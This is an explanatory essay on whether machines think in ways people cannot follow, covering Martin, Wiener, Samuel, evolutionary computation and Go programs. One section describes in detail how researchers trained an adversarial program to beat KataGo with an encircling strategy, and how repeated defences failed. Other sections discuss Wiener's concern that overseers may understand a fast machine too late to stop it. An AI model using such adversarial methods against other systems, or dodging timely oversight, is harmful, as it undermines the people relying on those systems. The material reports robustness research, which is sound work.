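# Alien intelligence: the claim that machines think in ways people cannot follow

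## The claim and where it comes from

Alien intelligence is a name for machine thinking that is fundamentally unlike human thinking and that people often cannot understand. The name comes from *After the Internet*, in which the British technology consultant James Martin (2000) argued that computers were no longer merely carrying out human logic. He thought they were developing a radically different intelligence, more powerful than human intelligence within the areas it focused on, and he tied this idea to predictions about business, safety and the future of programming. Others had made similar arguments before him. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that machines might work too fast for their operators to follow, and Publishers Weekly's notice of *After Thought*, an earlier book by James Bailey, describes a new breed of computers that change their own programs as they compute.

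This account of Martin's position rests on press reports and interviews, not on the full text of the book. The most detailed is a profile by the journalist Brad Lemley, which the magazine Discover ran in mid-2001. Techdirt's *Predicting The Far Out Future* (2001) recommended the profile but told readers they need not automatically believe Martin. The newspaper version from that August, Lemley's *Computers as saviors* (2001), survives as a copy on a mailing list.

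Martin (1933–2013) grew up in a poor family in a Leicestershire village. He told Santamaria (2010), in *The Time Is Now*, that his father had suggested he become a postman. He won a scholarship to Oxford, studied physics and later joined IBM, which sent him to America, where he worked as a programmer on Sabre, American Airlines' reservation system. On Boxing Day 1962 the president of IBM's international business spent the day questioning him about his idea that computers could communicate over telephone lines. In *The Wired Society* (1977) he forecast that by 2000 millions of people would use networked machines to exchange electronic mail, shop, trade stocks and work from home. That forecast largely explains why companies were paying him up to $35,000 a day in 2001 for his predictions, but it is fairly weak evidence that he was also right about minds.

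In the 1980s Martin led the development of computer-aided systems engineering, in which software produces other software from a description of what a business needs. Lemley calls him the father of the field. Martin had already spent years trying to automate programming, so one can read his later enthusiasm for software that nobody writes at all as the next step in the same project.

### Why he gave up on imitating people

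Martin thought that the field of artificial intelligence had the wrong goal. He told Lemley that its researchers in the 1960s and 1970s kept promising computers as intelligent as people within twenty years, but that by 2001 nobody could get close to programming what a mosquito does. He concluded that engineers should stop trying to copy human thought and instead exploit what computers do in their own way. People would keep the creative tasks and leave the drudgery of carrying them out to machines that were powerful, mysterious and oddly naive.

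Martin's view set him apart from the other well-known futurists of the day. UFO Magazine (2002) printed extracts from radio interviews in which the roboticist Hans Moravec expected robots to reason like humans by 2040, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines through tiny devices in the brain. Martin objected that almost everything written on the subject assumed computers would become intelligent in the way humans are, while he saw something "absolutely different" developing.

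Martin's argument from the mosquito is weaker than it looks, because forty years of failure to imitate people showed only that imitation was hard with the methods of the time. Martin later softened the point himself. By 2010 he was telling Santamaria that computers would get better at imitating aspects of human intelligence, and that this would help people use the alien kind.

### What the name bundles together

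Martin made several claims at once, and they need separate evidence.

Martin explained that he chose the word "alien" because machine intelligence would be completely different from human intelligence and people would often be unable to understand it. He treated these as one idea, but a machine can work differently from a person and still be understood. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies in binary, using steps that schoolchildren don't use, and an engineer can explain every one of them.

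Martin also claimed that machines would be a billion times superior to people, "but only in narrow, specific ways". There is no accepted scale on which one mind could be a billion times as intelligent as another. The figure makes more sense as a statement about speed, because he said in the radio interviews that the largest computers were already millions of times faster than the human brain and could become hundreds of billions of times faster. Even if these numbers are right, a machine that calculates faster does not necessarily think differently or do any particular job better, and its performance has to be checked job by job.

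The reports differ on how much people would fail to understand. Lemley gives the strongest version, describing in his own words machines that work "in ways no human being can understand". Martin is more careful in his recorded statements, saying that people would fail to understand the machines "in many cases" and would not "necessarily" be able to follow the logic behind a computer's advice. The reason he gave UFO Magazine's interviewer was that the machines would work fast and independently, often doing things nobody had programmed. This is a decent reason to expect machine thinking to be hard to follow in practice, where people do not understand it now but might with more time, better tools or a proper explanation. It gives little support to the much stronger claim that some machine thinking is beyond understanding in principle, so that no human could ever grasp it even with that help.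 Martin did not distinguish the two in these interviews.

Martin expected people to create such machines by "breeding" software and chips through a computerised form of natural selection, with thousands of generations passing every second. He predicted that within as little as ten years "breeding factories" the size of a General Motors assembly plant, full of supercomputers, would be producing software and chips and distributing them over the internet. In 2010 he was still defending the idea, now called "non-human-like intelligence", and he told Santamaria that it could breed its own software. This goes further than his earlier prediction, because people who run a breeding program still decide what it should breed for, and they might have less to decide if software bred its own successors.

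The economic claim is the least well documented. Martin said that throughout human history people had wanted more than they had the means to get, and that this "may well be reversing". His examples were mostly of convenience and health, such as doors and cash machines that recognise a face, or programs that predict a heart attack from medical and genetic data. The profile also mentions entrepreneurs making vast fortunes, but only in connection with his 1977 forecast about networks. The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a sharper version of the claim in *Call Them Artificial Aliens* (2015), arguing that in a connected world thinking differently is the source of innovation and wealth. On that view a machine's difference from people is itself worth money, but Martin's examples do not depend on this.

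Finally, Martin believed that people would stay in control. He compared the machines to savants, people with one extraordinary ability and little general competence, and argued that someone with general intelligence will always find ways to control someone without it. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, feared that computers would make human beings useless or turn on them. Martin replied that people and machines think too differently to be in competition. He expected accidents, such as faulty software causing two 800-passenger jets to collide, but he trusted people to notice and correct what went wrong.

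This reassurance depends on the claim that the machines are narrow, so it does not apply to any machine that is not. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that people will not understand the machines, because correcting a fault usually requires some idea of what caused it. Martin seems to have recognized this difficulty. UFO Magazine reports him asking whether people will control the machines or the machines will control people. In 2010 he accepted that there might be an explosion of intelligence beyond human understanding or control, but he rejected the idea of a sudden runaway and expected many transitions, in different areas at different times. Danaylov (2011), in *James Martin*, summed up Martin's position as "We Can Control Accelerating Technology".

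### Breeding a solution, step by step

This kind of breeding is called evolutionary computation. It produces programs or designs by repeatedly making random changes and selecting among the results by score. According to Lemley, in *Machines that Think*, John Holland and his students at the University of Michigan created the first genetic algorithms, the best-known form of evolutionary computation, in the 1960s.

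A van can carry 14 kg, and there are six parcels to choose from. Parcel A weighs 7 kg and earns £9, B weighs 5 kg and earns £8, C 4 kg and £7, D 3 kg and £4, E 6 kg and £5, and F 2 kg and £3. A string of six digits can describe any load, with a 1 for each parcel on the van and a 0 for each parcel left behind. The program begins with a *population* of four random strings and gives each a *score* equal to the money the load earns, or zero if the load is too heavy.

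| String | Parcels | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 011000 | B, C | 9 kg | 15 |
| 100100 | A, D | 10 kg | 13 |
| 000011 | E, F | 8 kg | 8 |
| 110100 | A, B, D | 15 kg | 0 |

In the next step, *selection*, the program keeps the two strings with the highest scores, 011000 and 100100, and deletes the others. In *crossover*, it cuts both survivors in the middle and swaps the halves. Joining the first half of 011000 to the second half of 100100 gives 011100, which is parcels B, C and D, weighing 12 kg and scoring 19, more than either parent. (The other child, 100000, is parcel A alone and scores 9.) *Mutation* then flips an occasional digit at random. If it flips the last digit of the better child, the string becomes 011101, or parcels B, C, D and F, which weigh exactly 14 kg and score 22. No other load scores as high. A real run would need more luck or more generations than this one, and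 it stops when new generations bring little or no improvement.

Six parcels allow only 64 loads, so a computer could try them all. Sixty parcels allow more than a billion billion, and the method becomes useful for problems of this size. Konrad Feldman, who worked at a software firm in the field, told Lemley that trying every possibility soon takes years or even centuries of computer time. Evolution usually finds a good answer, but it cannot guarantee the best one.

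The winning load leaves behind parcel A, the most valuable of the six. A dispatcher who loaded the most valuable parcels first would end up with A, B and F, worth £20. Nobody told the program to load differently, and it produces a string and a score but no explanation of why the string is good. With six parcels, anyone can work that out in a minute. It may be far harder when the string encodes a long program or the wiring of a robot. Discover reported robotics researcher Inman Harvey's view that people cannot analyse how evolved robots work at all.

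People still choose the score, and the outcome depends heavily on it. At Brandeis University, Jordan Pollack and Hod Lipson started with simple bodies made of plastic bars, some rigid and some able to expand and contract, and scored them on how fast they moved across a flat surface. After several hundred generations they had hopping and wriggling robots that no engineer had designed. The British artist William Latham used his own taste instead of a formula. His program showed him nine variants of a shape, he picked the one he liked, and the program produced nine more from it. Latham compared the work to gardening, whereas Martin had in mind people doing the creating and machines carrying it out.

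### Chips that can change their wiring

The same procedure works on hardware. The manufacturer of an ordinary chip fixes its circuit permanently, but users can change the circuit of a field-programmable gate array, the type of chip on which Martin placed his hopes. It holds many small electronic parts, and the user loads a string of digits that determines how they are connected.

An engineer can evolve a circuit by treating such a string like the parcel string. The engineer loads each candidate onto the chip, measures how well the chip does the task, keeps the better strings, crosses and mutates them, and loads the results. A researcher recalled in Times Higher Education that he had this idea in the summer of 1992, when he realised that a circuit that could be reprogrammed repeatedly might also evolve.

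### Neural networks, training and language models

Martin also predicted an explosion in artificial neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that nobody writes by hand. It has many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on to the next layer. The first layer receives the input, such as the brightness of every dot in a photograph, and the last gives the answer, such as how likely the photograph is to show a cat.

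Training is the process that sets the weights. A network with a single weight, currently 3, might need to turn the input 2 into the output 10. It multiplies 2 by 3 and gets 6, which is 4 too low. Raising the weight would raise the output, so the training program raises it a little, to 3.5. This makes the output 7 and reduces the error to 3. After many small corrections, the weight settles near 5. A real network has millions or billions of weights and must do well on a huge number of examples, but training works the same way. For each weight, the program calculates which direction would reduce the error and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction.

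This is more directed than breeding, which tries random changes and keeps whatever scores well. But in both methods a person chooses the goal and the examples, and the procedure finds the numbers, which is what matters for Martin's argument. An engineer can print out every weight in a trained network and still have little idea what the network does with them.

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Given the words "The capital of France is", it produces a probability for every possible next piece of text, and training raises the probability of "Paris" because such sentences tend to continue that way. To write a passage, the program repeatedly picks a likely next piece of text, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Developers train the model further, on examples of good answers and on scores for its own attempts, until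 it answers questions and carries out tasks instead of merely continuing a passage.

### Who uses the idea now

People who call machines alien today mostly mean trained networks, and rarely bred programs. Kelly suggested that AI might as well stand for "alien intelligence". He stressed that a machine's thinking need not be faster or deeper than a person's to count as different, and might even be simpler. The historian Yuval Noah Harari also reads AI as "alien intelligence", to stress that such systems make decisions and produce ideas in a way that is not human. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, has altered the inner workings of image-generating networks and presented the resulting strange pictures as a glimpse of what an alien mind might see.

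## Exceeding human thinking and differing from it

A machine exceeds people at a task when it does the task better than they do, whatever its method. It differs from them when it uses different steps or concepts, or makes different errors, whether its results are better or worse. Martin treated the two as the same. A score can show that a machine exceeds people but not that it differs from them, because two players may reach the same score in different ways. To show a difference, one has to look at how the machine works or where it goes wrong.

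A machine can exceed human thinking without differing from it, and can differ from it without exceeding it. A program that does long division by the school method is faster and more reliable than any schoolchild but follows the same steps. A program with a bug may follow steps that no child would think of and get the wrong answer.

A program that beats everyone at a game must play some moves that its opponents would not have played, but it need not think differently from them to do so. Someone who reasoned just as professionals do, and never got tired or careless, would also play better moves than they do.

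The board game Go provides an example of every combination. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learns by playing against itself, but it also has settings that make it play more like a person. KataGo's release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), mention one example setting named after 5 kyu, the rank of a mid-level amateur, and another that keeps some human style while playing at a level the notes call "possibly mildly-superhuman".

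| | Like people | Unlike people |
|---|---|---|
| **Better than people** | KataGo in its strongest human-style setting | KataGo in its normal setting, stronger than any professional |
| **Worse than people** | KataGo set to play like a middling amateur | A program trained only to beat KataGo, which loses to amateurs |

KataGo's human-style settings make it resemble human players only in the moves it produces. It may still reach those moves by steps that no human player uses, whereas the long-division program follows the same steps as the schoolchild.

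### The space of possible minds

Many people expect machines to be alien before they have looked at any particular machine, and the usual reason is an argument about how many kinds of mind there could be. It goes back to the British philosopher Aaron Sloman (1984), who argued in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* that no single line divides things with minds from things without them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, took up the idea in 2008 and drew a map on which all of humanity is a tiny dot. Their ideas combine into this argument:

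1. Many kinds of mind are possible.
2. Human minds fill a small region of the space of possible minds.
3. The people who build machines are not aiming at that region.
4. So the minds they build will probably fall outside it.

The idea that many kinds of mind are possible is easy to accept. Sloman expected the space of possible minds to have "not two but many extremes", in a passage that Mind Matters (2022) reproduces, and he recommended comparing systems in detail instead of arguing about which of them have the essence of mind. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, includes extraterrestrial minds and minds that evolution could have produced but never did. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats every mind as a piece of software and proves that there are infinitely many. That result is easy to reach under this definition, though, because adding a line that does nothing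 creates a new program but doesn't change how it thinks.

Yudkowsky drew humanity as a tiny dot among possible minds because members of a sexually reproducing species have to share one basic brain design. He also argued that a trillion bits can describe about 2 to the power of a trillion different minds, so any statement of the form "all minds do this" has that many chances to be false. He concluded that people should not generalise about minds as such. But the same objection applies to the claim that all machine minds are unlike human ones.

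Counting doesn't settle how small the human region is either, because that would take a measure of the distance between minds, and there is no agreed one. Minds that face the same problems may also reach similar solutions. Kelly puts human thinking in a small corner of the space of possible minds, but he expects some of its traits to be as common among minds as bilateral symmetry is among animals.

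How much a machine's thinking differs from people's depends a lot on what its builders aim for. Kelly wrote in 2015 that people were giving machines the statistical skill that people lack, precisely so that the machines would not think like them. Ordinary KataGo fits this description fairly well, since its training rewards winning rather than playing like a person. Language models fit it badly because their training begins with predicting text, most of which people wrote, so their developers are aiming for human thinking, or at least for what it produces.

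Training corrects a language model when it predicts the wrong word, but not when it reaches the right word by a nonhuman method. But text contains much of people's thinking, including worked solutions and typical mistakes, and a model that predicts it well has to reproduce those patterns somehow. Later training may move the model away from human methods. When developers score a model's own attempts at a task, they reward success, much as KataGo's training does, and a successful method need not be a human one. So the premise that builders aim for something other than human thinking is true of some systems and false, or only partly true, of others.

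*The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017) gives a reason to expect alien results anyway. In theory, all computers are equivalent given unlimited memory and time. Real machines have neither, so Kelly argues that the material a mind runs on affects which kinds of thinking are practical, and that only something like brain tissue will produce very human-like thought. He is right that time matters, but his conclusion goes too far. Hardware makes some steps faster than others, but a fast enough machine can still do the slower ones in a practical amount of time.

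The weakest part of the argument is probably its claim that a machine mind is likely to differ from a human one. That would be justified if engineers picked minds at random from the whole space, but they don't. In a discussion titled *The Design Space of Minds in General*, opened by MinibearRex (2012), one reader asked about the much smaller set of AIs that people could invent in the near term. Nobody knows how that set is distributed around the human region. The argument gives a good reason not to assume that a machine thinks like a person, but one would still have to check whether a given machine differs.

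### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

The idea of a space of minds also complicates the claim that machines exceed people. Kelly argues that if intelligence has many dimensions, "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He asks how anyone would rank an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla by intelligence. There is no scientific basis for such a ranking, because animals are good at different things. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly thinks of calculators and search engines similarly.

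Suppose there were only two abilities, memory and planning, each marked out of ten. A person scores 5 for memory and 8 for planning, and a machine scores 9 and 6. The machine is ahead overall only if memory counts for more than a third of the total. No fact about the person or the machine determines how much memory should count, so Kelly is right that there is no single answer to which is smarter. But a second machine that scored 9 for both would be ahead of the person however much memory counted.

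Kelly doubts that there will ever be a machine like that. He thinks that engineers cannot optimise every dimension at once, and that no single system will do everything better than people do. On his website, The Technium, he says he assumes that trade-offs rule. This is reasonable for designs limited to the same resources, but less convincing when one design can use more than another. A lorry is faster than a bicycle and also carries more, because it burns fuel, and a data centre can use far more energy than a brain. Even if there are many dimensions, one system could lead on all of them.

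A single task also provides its own measure of success. Go requires memory, calculation and judgement, but each game ends in a win or a loss, so "better at Go than any person" has a fairly clear meaning. Kelly accepts that machines already exceed people in particular dimensions, and his argument does not apply to claims this narrow.

A July 2026 match in Seoul between Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, and the AI KataGo gave a recent measure of the gap. Shin said beforehand that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", as Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, so he began each of the three games with a two-stone handicap, an advantage of roughly 18 points. He resigned the first game, won the second by 4.5 points, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, and won the third by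 11.5, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

The time limits favoured Shin. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, says that he had five hours and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns. Under these conditions the gap looks close to two stones, much less than the six some analysts had suggested. However, three games are a small sample, and Shin said he was not confident he could beat KataGo consistently even with the handicap.

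The match also showed differences in style, not all of which helped the machine. KataGo's first reply in the opening game was an approach people rarely play. Shin thought the move might have cost KataGo about a point, but it made his month of preparation useless. After the final game he told reporters that the program's weakness was being "too perfect", because it takes no desperate risks when it is behind. A human player who had given away 18 points might well have taken such risks.

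Shin plays so much like a machine that he is nicknamed "Shin-telligence". In the second game he played a sequence of more than 50 moves without a mistake, a type of sequence that became known through Go programs. The commentator Park Jung-sang told The Korea Times that without ten years of learning from AI, even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult. Some of the gap in strength seems to have closed because people began to play more like the machines.

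### How a weak player beats KataGo

A program can be far stronger than any professional and still lose to a plan that an amateur would see through. Wang, Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) by training a second program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. The search follows possible continuations, applies the network to the resulting positions and chooses a move. Researchers measure search in visits, which are roughly the positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

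The adversary started with random weights and played against fixed copies of KataGo. It could run positions through KataGo's network but had no access to the network's weights. An untrained adversary would lose almost every game to the full program, so the team started it against an early version. As it began to win, they moved it on to stronger versions and then gave KataGo more search. The adversary learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the team blocked this trick with a hand-written rule, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They then repeated the training, and a new adversary found a strategy that was much harder to block.

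The adversary's new plan is to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a group of the adversary's own, then surround the ring from outside. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. Its estimated probability of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before it loses the whole ring. With 4,096 visits, KataGo lost 97% of its games this way. With ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good home hardware, it still lost 72%.

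The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. This gives Kelly's argument some support even within a single game. KataGo plays better than people against opponents who play normally, but no single ranking of KataGo, the adversary and a human amateur predicts every result.

People can use the plan too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played the same way without help from a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving it nine stones, a handicap with which a professional would beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the plan to beat several other top programs. Wang and colleagues say that experts can do this, and it would be a stretch to conclude that any casual player could. The only result they report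 for amateurs is that they beat the adversary.

KataGo's developers began repairing the program in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The old adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training against the repaired program, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. They attacked later versions of KataGo that had trained on many more of these positions. They ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. They built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's, in case the weakness came from the network type. The table gives the results of encircling attacks against each defence.

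| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, before any repair | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, first repair | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more training on such positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, further training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
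| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped somewhat. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the nine-round version, won 81% of games against that version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. However, none of the defences stopped every new attack, and human experts could still carry out several of the attacks by hand. Training also revealed a quite different weakness, which *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work from the research organisation FAR.AI, calls the "gift attack", in which KataGo gives up two stones for no apparent reason. This attack beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits.

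The successful encircling attacks look to a person like small variations on one idea, all about equally easy to stop, but a slightly different ring can be a new problem for the trained programs. Tseng and colleagues conclude that even after training on many examples, the programs fail to represent a feature of the board that amateurs learn easily. This is stronger evidence that the programs think differently from people than any unusual opening move, because a strong human player might try an odd opening but would not keep losing large groups to the same plan.

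The vision transformer result also bears on the argument about possible minds, in which Yudkowsky suggested that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. Two programs with different kinds of network shared a very specific blind spot. Both had learned by playing against themselves, which Tseng and colleagues consider the most likely common cause. At least in this case, the training method seems to have mattered more than the design.

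These measurements only cover KataGo up to May 2024. The release notes from August 2024 to May 2026 list no fix, but this is weak evidence because a fix would more likely come through new training data than through a new release. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo* reports Shin's view before his match. He said players could lure an AI into mistakes with clever moves in the days of AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, but now have to meet it with skill. This is a very strong player's opinion, not a test of the encircling plan. According to press accounts, he won by ordinary means, cutting a large group in two in the second game and concentrating on territory in the third.

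### Whether the label misleads

Some critics object to calling any of this alien intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Alien Intelligence*, by Carrico, who teaches rhetoric, responds to Benjamin Bratton, a professor of visual arts. Bratton had argued in The New York Times that people look for human qualities in machines and so may fail to recognise AI in other forms. Carrico agrees that films about jealous or cruel computers are a bad guide to the risks. But he asks why, if we no longer think machines are malicious, we should still think they are intelligent. If a bulldozer with an unconscious driver rolls into a crowded street, crediting the bulldozer with a mind doesn't help anyone understand the danger.

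He thinks the label also does harm because it draws attention away from the people who write, pay for and use the software. He blames the 2008 financial crisis on bankers and regulators, not on inscrutable trading programs, and he rejects the term "autonomous weapon" because someone always decides to deploy the weapon.

The point about responsibility holds however a machine works inside. If a bank let a program with a blind spot like KataGo's run its trading, the bank should be responsible for the losses. But people can be responsible for a machine without understanding how it differs from them. Go players, including professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its weakness before their attack. Holding KataGo's developers responsible would not have revealed the flaw, which the team found by training a program to look for mistakes.

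Carrico's doubts about the word "intelligence" are harder to settle, but they matter little here because KataGo's play can be described without the word. KataGo beats the best professionals in even games, and it loses ring-shaped groups that an amateur would save.

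## Ways in which people can fail to follow a machine

Martin said that people would often be unable to follow a machine's thinking, which can mean at least five things. The machine may be too fast, its working may be too long, or people may not have found an explanation yet. The machine may also use concepts that people lack, or it may be impossible for any human ever to understand. Only the last of these puts a machine beyond human understanding in principle.

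| Obstacle | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| Speed | One person could follow a full record of the work, given time to read it |
| Length | Nobody has time to read the whole record, but a person can follow any part of it and say what that part is for |
| A missing explanation | People can check the parts but cannot say why they work, until someone explains it in terms they already know |
| Missing concepts | The explanation uses an idea that people do not have yet, but they can learn it |
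| The limits of the human mind | No amount of time, tools or teaching would help anyone |

A single move by KataGo can illustrate all five. When the program examines 4,096 positions before a move, nobody can keep up. The obstacle is speed, because a player who spent ten seconds on each position in a record of the search would finish in a little over eleven hours. With ten million positions, the obstacle is length, because the same reading would take nine and a half years at eight hours a day.

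Someone who read the full record of KataGo's calculations would still not know why it chose the move. The record would show that its network gave good odds of winning in the positions that followed, but not why. A professional might eventually work out that the move protects a weak group nearby, which any club player would understand. In that case, only an explanation had been missing. Alternatively, the network might respond to a pattern that players have no name for and could learn to see only by studying many examples, if at all. If some of them learned to see it, they had lacked a concept that they were able to acquire. If they all failed, the pattern might be beyond human understanding, or they might just need a better teacher.

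People can measure a machine's speed and the length of its record, but they can't tell whether an explanation will need new concepts until somebody finds one. Failed attempts, however many, don't prove that no explanation exists. When experts report that nobody understands a machine, they have usually shown only that nobody has found an explanation. Lemley's claim that no human being can understand it is much stronger and needs a separate argument.

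### Wiener's argument about time

Speed was the obstacle that worried Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began with a belief he wanted people to give up, that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. Many took this to mean that people could always step in and change what a machine was doing. His case against them runs roughly as follows:

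1. A learning machine can outdo its designer at a task.
2. People may eventually understand any machine they build, but not necessarily as fast as it works.
3. So they may understand what it did only after it has finished.
4. To prevent a disaster, they need to know in time that something is going wrong.
5. So their criticism may come too late to matter.

Wiener's evidence for the first step came from checkers (draughts). The simplest game-playing program scores each legal move by adding up fixed weights for things like captured pieces and freedom of movement, then plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also periodically reviews its earlier games to look for weights that fit the games it won better than those it lost or drew. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such programs were clearly better than the people who had written them, though still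 clumsy in the endgame. He did not think this took superior intelligence, since machines often did a task better merely because they were faster and more precise.

In the second step, he conceded that people may be able to comprehend the behaviour of any machine they can build "sooner or later", but wrote that this might take them years or even generations. His argument therefore requires only a machine that works faster than people can understand it, not one that is beyond understanding in principle.

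Wiener compared people in charge of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he gets no signals from them about his position. Similarly, people may be able to switch a machine off but not know when to do it. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere once a machine has started, they should make sure they have given it the purpose they want. A machine that learned from war games, for example, might win on points in a war that the nation does not survive.

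Wiener infers too quickly that a programmer who loses a game to a machine has lost control of it. He thought that the checkers programs had already escaped the fully effective control of their makers, but a programmer who loses at checkers can still switch the program off. In another of his examples, a bottle factory set to maximum output bankrupts its owner, who learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner could have prevented this just by counting the bottles, without understanding the machinery. The argument works better for machines that act fast and irreversibly, and whose results look fine until it is too late.

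### What the programmer puts in

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, published a refutation in Science that September. *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, on the site Today in Science History, reproduces its core argument. Samuel argued that a machine has no will and does nothing until someone tells it how to proceed. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or secondary ones that it derives by following the programmer's rules. Apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He thought that anyone who disagreed had to believe either that magic exists or that human will is an illusion.

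Whether Samuel was right depends on what counts as putting something in. He gave his program a rule for adjusting its weights, but he did not choose the weights it ended up with. Similarly, someone who writes down the rules of multiplication has in a sense put in the answer to 7,319 × 8,467 without knowing what it is. If Samuel meant only that programmers put in results in this sense, he was right, but Wiener could agree, because Wiener's argument requires only that the programmer does not know the result in time. If Samuel meant that programmers know what will come out, the fact that programs have beaten their makers is evidence against him.

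Samuel did not change his mind about the dangers. Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" in *Artificial Intelligence*. In a comment on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) accepted that computers would take over many tasks Wiener had once thought too hard for them, but he still thought Wiener's followers were blaming the computer for people's failings. Carrico's complaint about the bulldozer is similar.

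The British mathematician I. J. Good held a view closer to Wiener's. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he recalled a cliché from computing conferences, that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do, except when it goes wrong. He wrote that the cliché had been useful for beginners, but it "has begun to wear thin" now that computers could play draughts and prove simple theorems. Some of their proofs were better than those the programmers would have thought of.

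Good's example concerns a triangle AOB in which the sides OA and OB are equal. Textbooks often prove that the angles at A and B are equal by drawing a line from O to the middle of the base and comparing the two halves. The proof Good credits to a program instead compares the triangle with its own mirror image, BOA. OA equals OB, OB equals OA, and the angle at O is the same in both, so the two triangles match and the angles at A and B must be equal. A machine can therefore surprise its programmers with an argument that is easy to follow. The Greek mathematician Pappus had used this one some 1,600 years earlier.

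In a footnote, Good expected programs that learn by reinforcement (strengthening whatever has led to success) to be harder to follow. He suggested that people tend to say a machine has made a judgement when its designers do not fully understand the logic of its decision. On this usage, if a program learns well enough to show judgement, its makers by definition do not fully follow it.

Learning systems have since given each side some support. Samuel's point about purposes holds for KataGo, which plays to win because its developers reward winning. But KataGo's blind spot for encircled groups also came from its training, and nobody had knowingly put it there. Nobody noticed it for years, as Wiener might have expected, although the machine's speed had little to do with the delay. The games were available to study, but apparently nobody had looked in the right place.

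Recent mathematics fits Wiener's argument more closely. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. The company said the solution took 88 hours, and formalising and checking it took 17 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes mathematicians still trying to follow the proof almost two months later. The delay does less harm than it would in a factory, because a theorem's truth does not depend on how quickly people understand it.

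Models have also produced results that nobody asked for. Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, describes a new result on the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with the prime numbers, as an "unintended byproduct" of a request to resolve a bigger question. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, a Ukrainian summary of a New Scientist report, describes an OpenAI proof about the complexity of circuits that answered a harder question than the one set. Outside researchers noticed this only after publication. Samuel's principle would not have helped anyone predict either result, though he could rightly reply that people set the original problems and that neither case shows a machine with a will.

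### A proof too long to read

Speed and length are hard to separate in a game, because the machine has to keep playing. People can take as long as they want to read a proof, so if they still cannot get through it, speed is not the problem.

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years until Percy Heawood found a mistake. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer.

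In their proof, Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours and considered such a map with as few countries as possible. If this map had a country with only three neighbours, they could take that country out, and four colours would be enough for the smaller map that remained. The three neighbours would use at most three of those colours, which would leave one for the missing country when it was put back. Four colours would then be enough for the whole map, so the smallest five-colour map cannot contain such a country. Appel and Haken listed over 1,800 more complicated arrangements of countries and showed that the smallest five-colour map would have to contain at least one of them. The computer then showed, case by case, that the map could not contain any of them, so no such map exists. This took more than a thousand hours of computing.

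By the tests above, the main obstacle to following the computer proof of the four colour theorem is its length. A mathematician can see what each case is for and how the check works, but nobody could check every case by hand. Some mathematicians also felt that the proof lacked an explanation, because so many separate cases gave no real reason why four colours should be enough.

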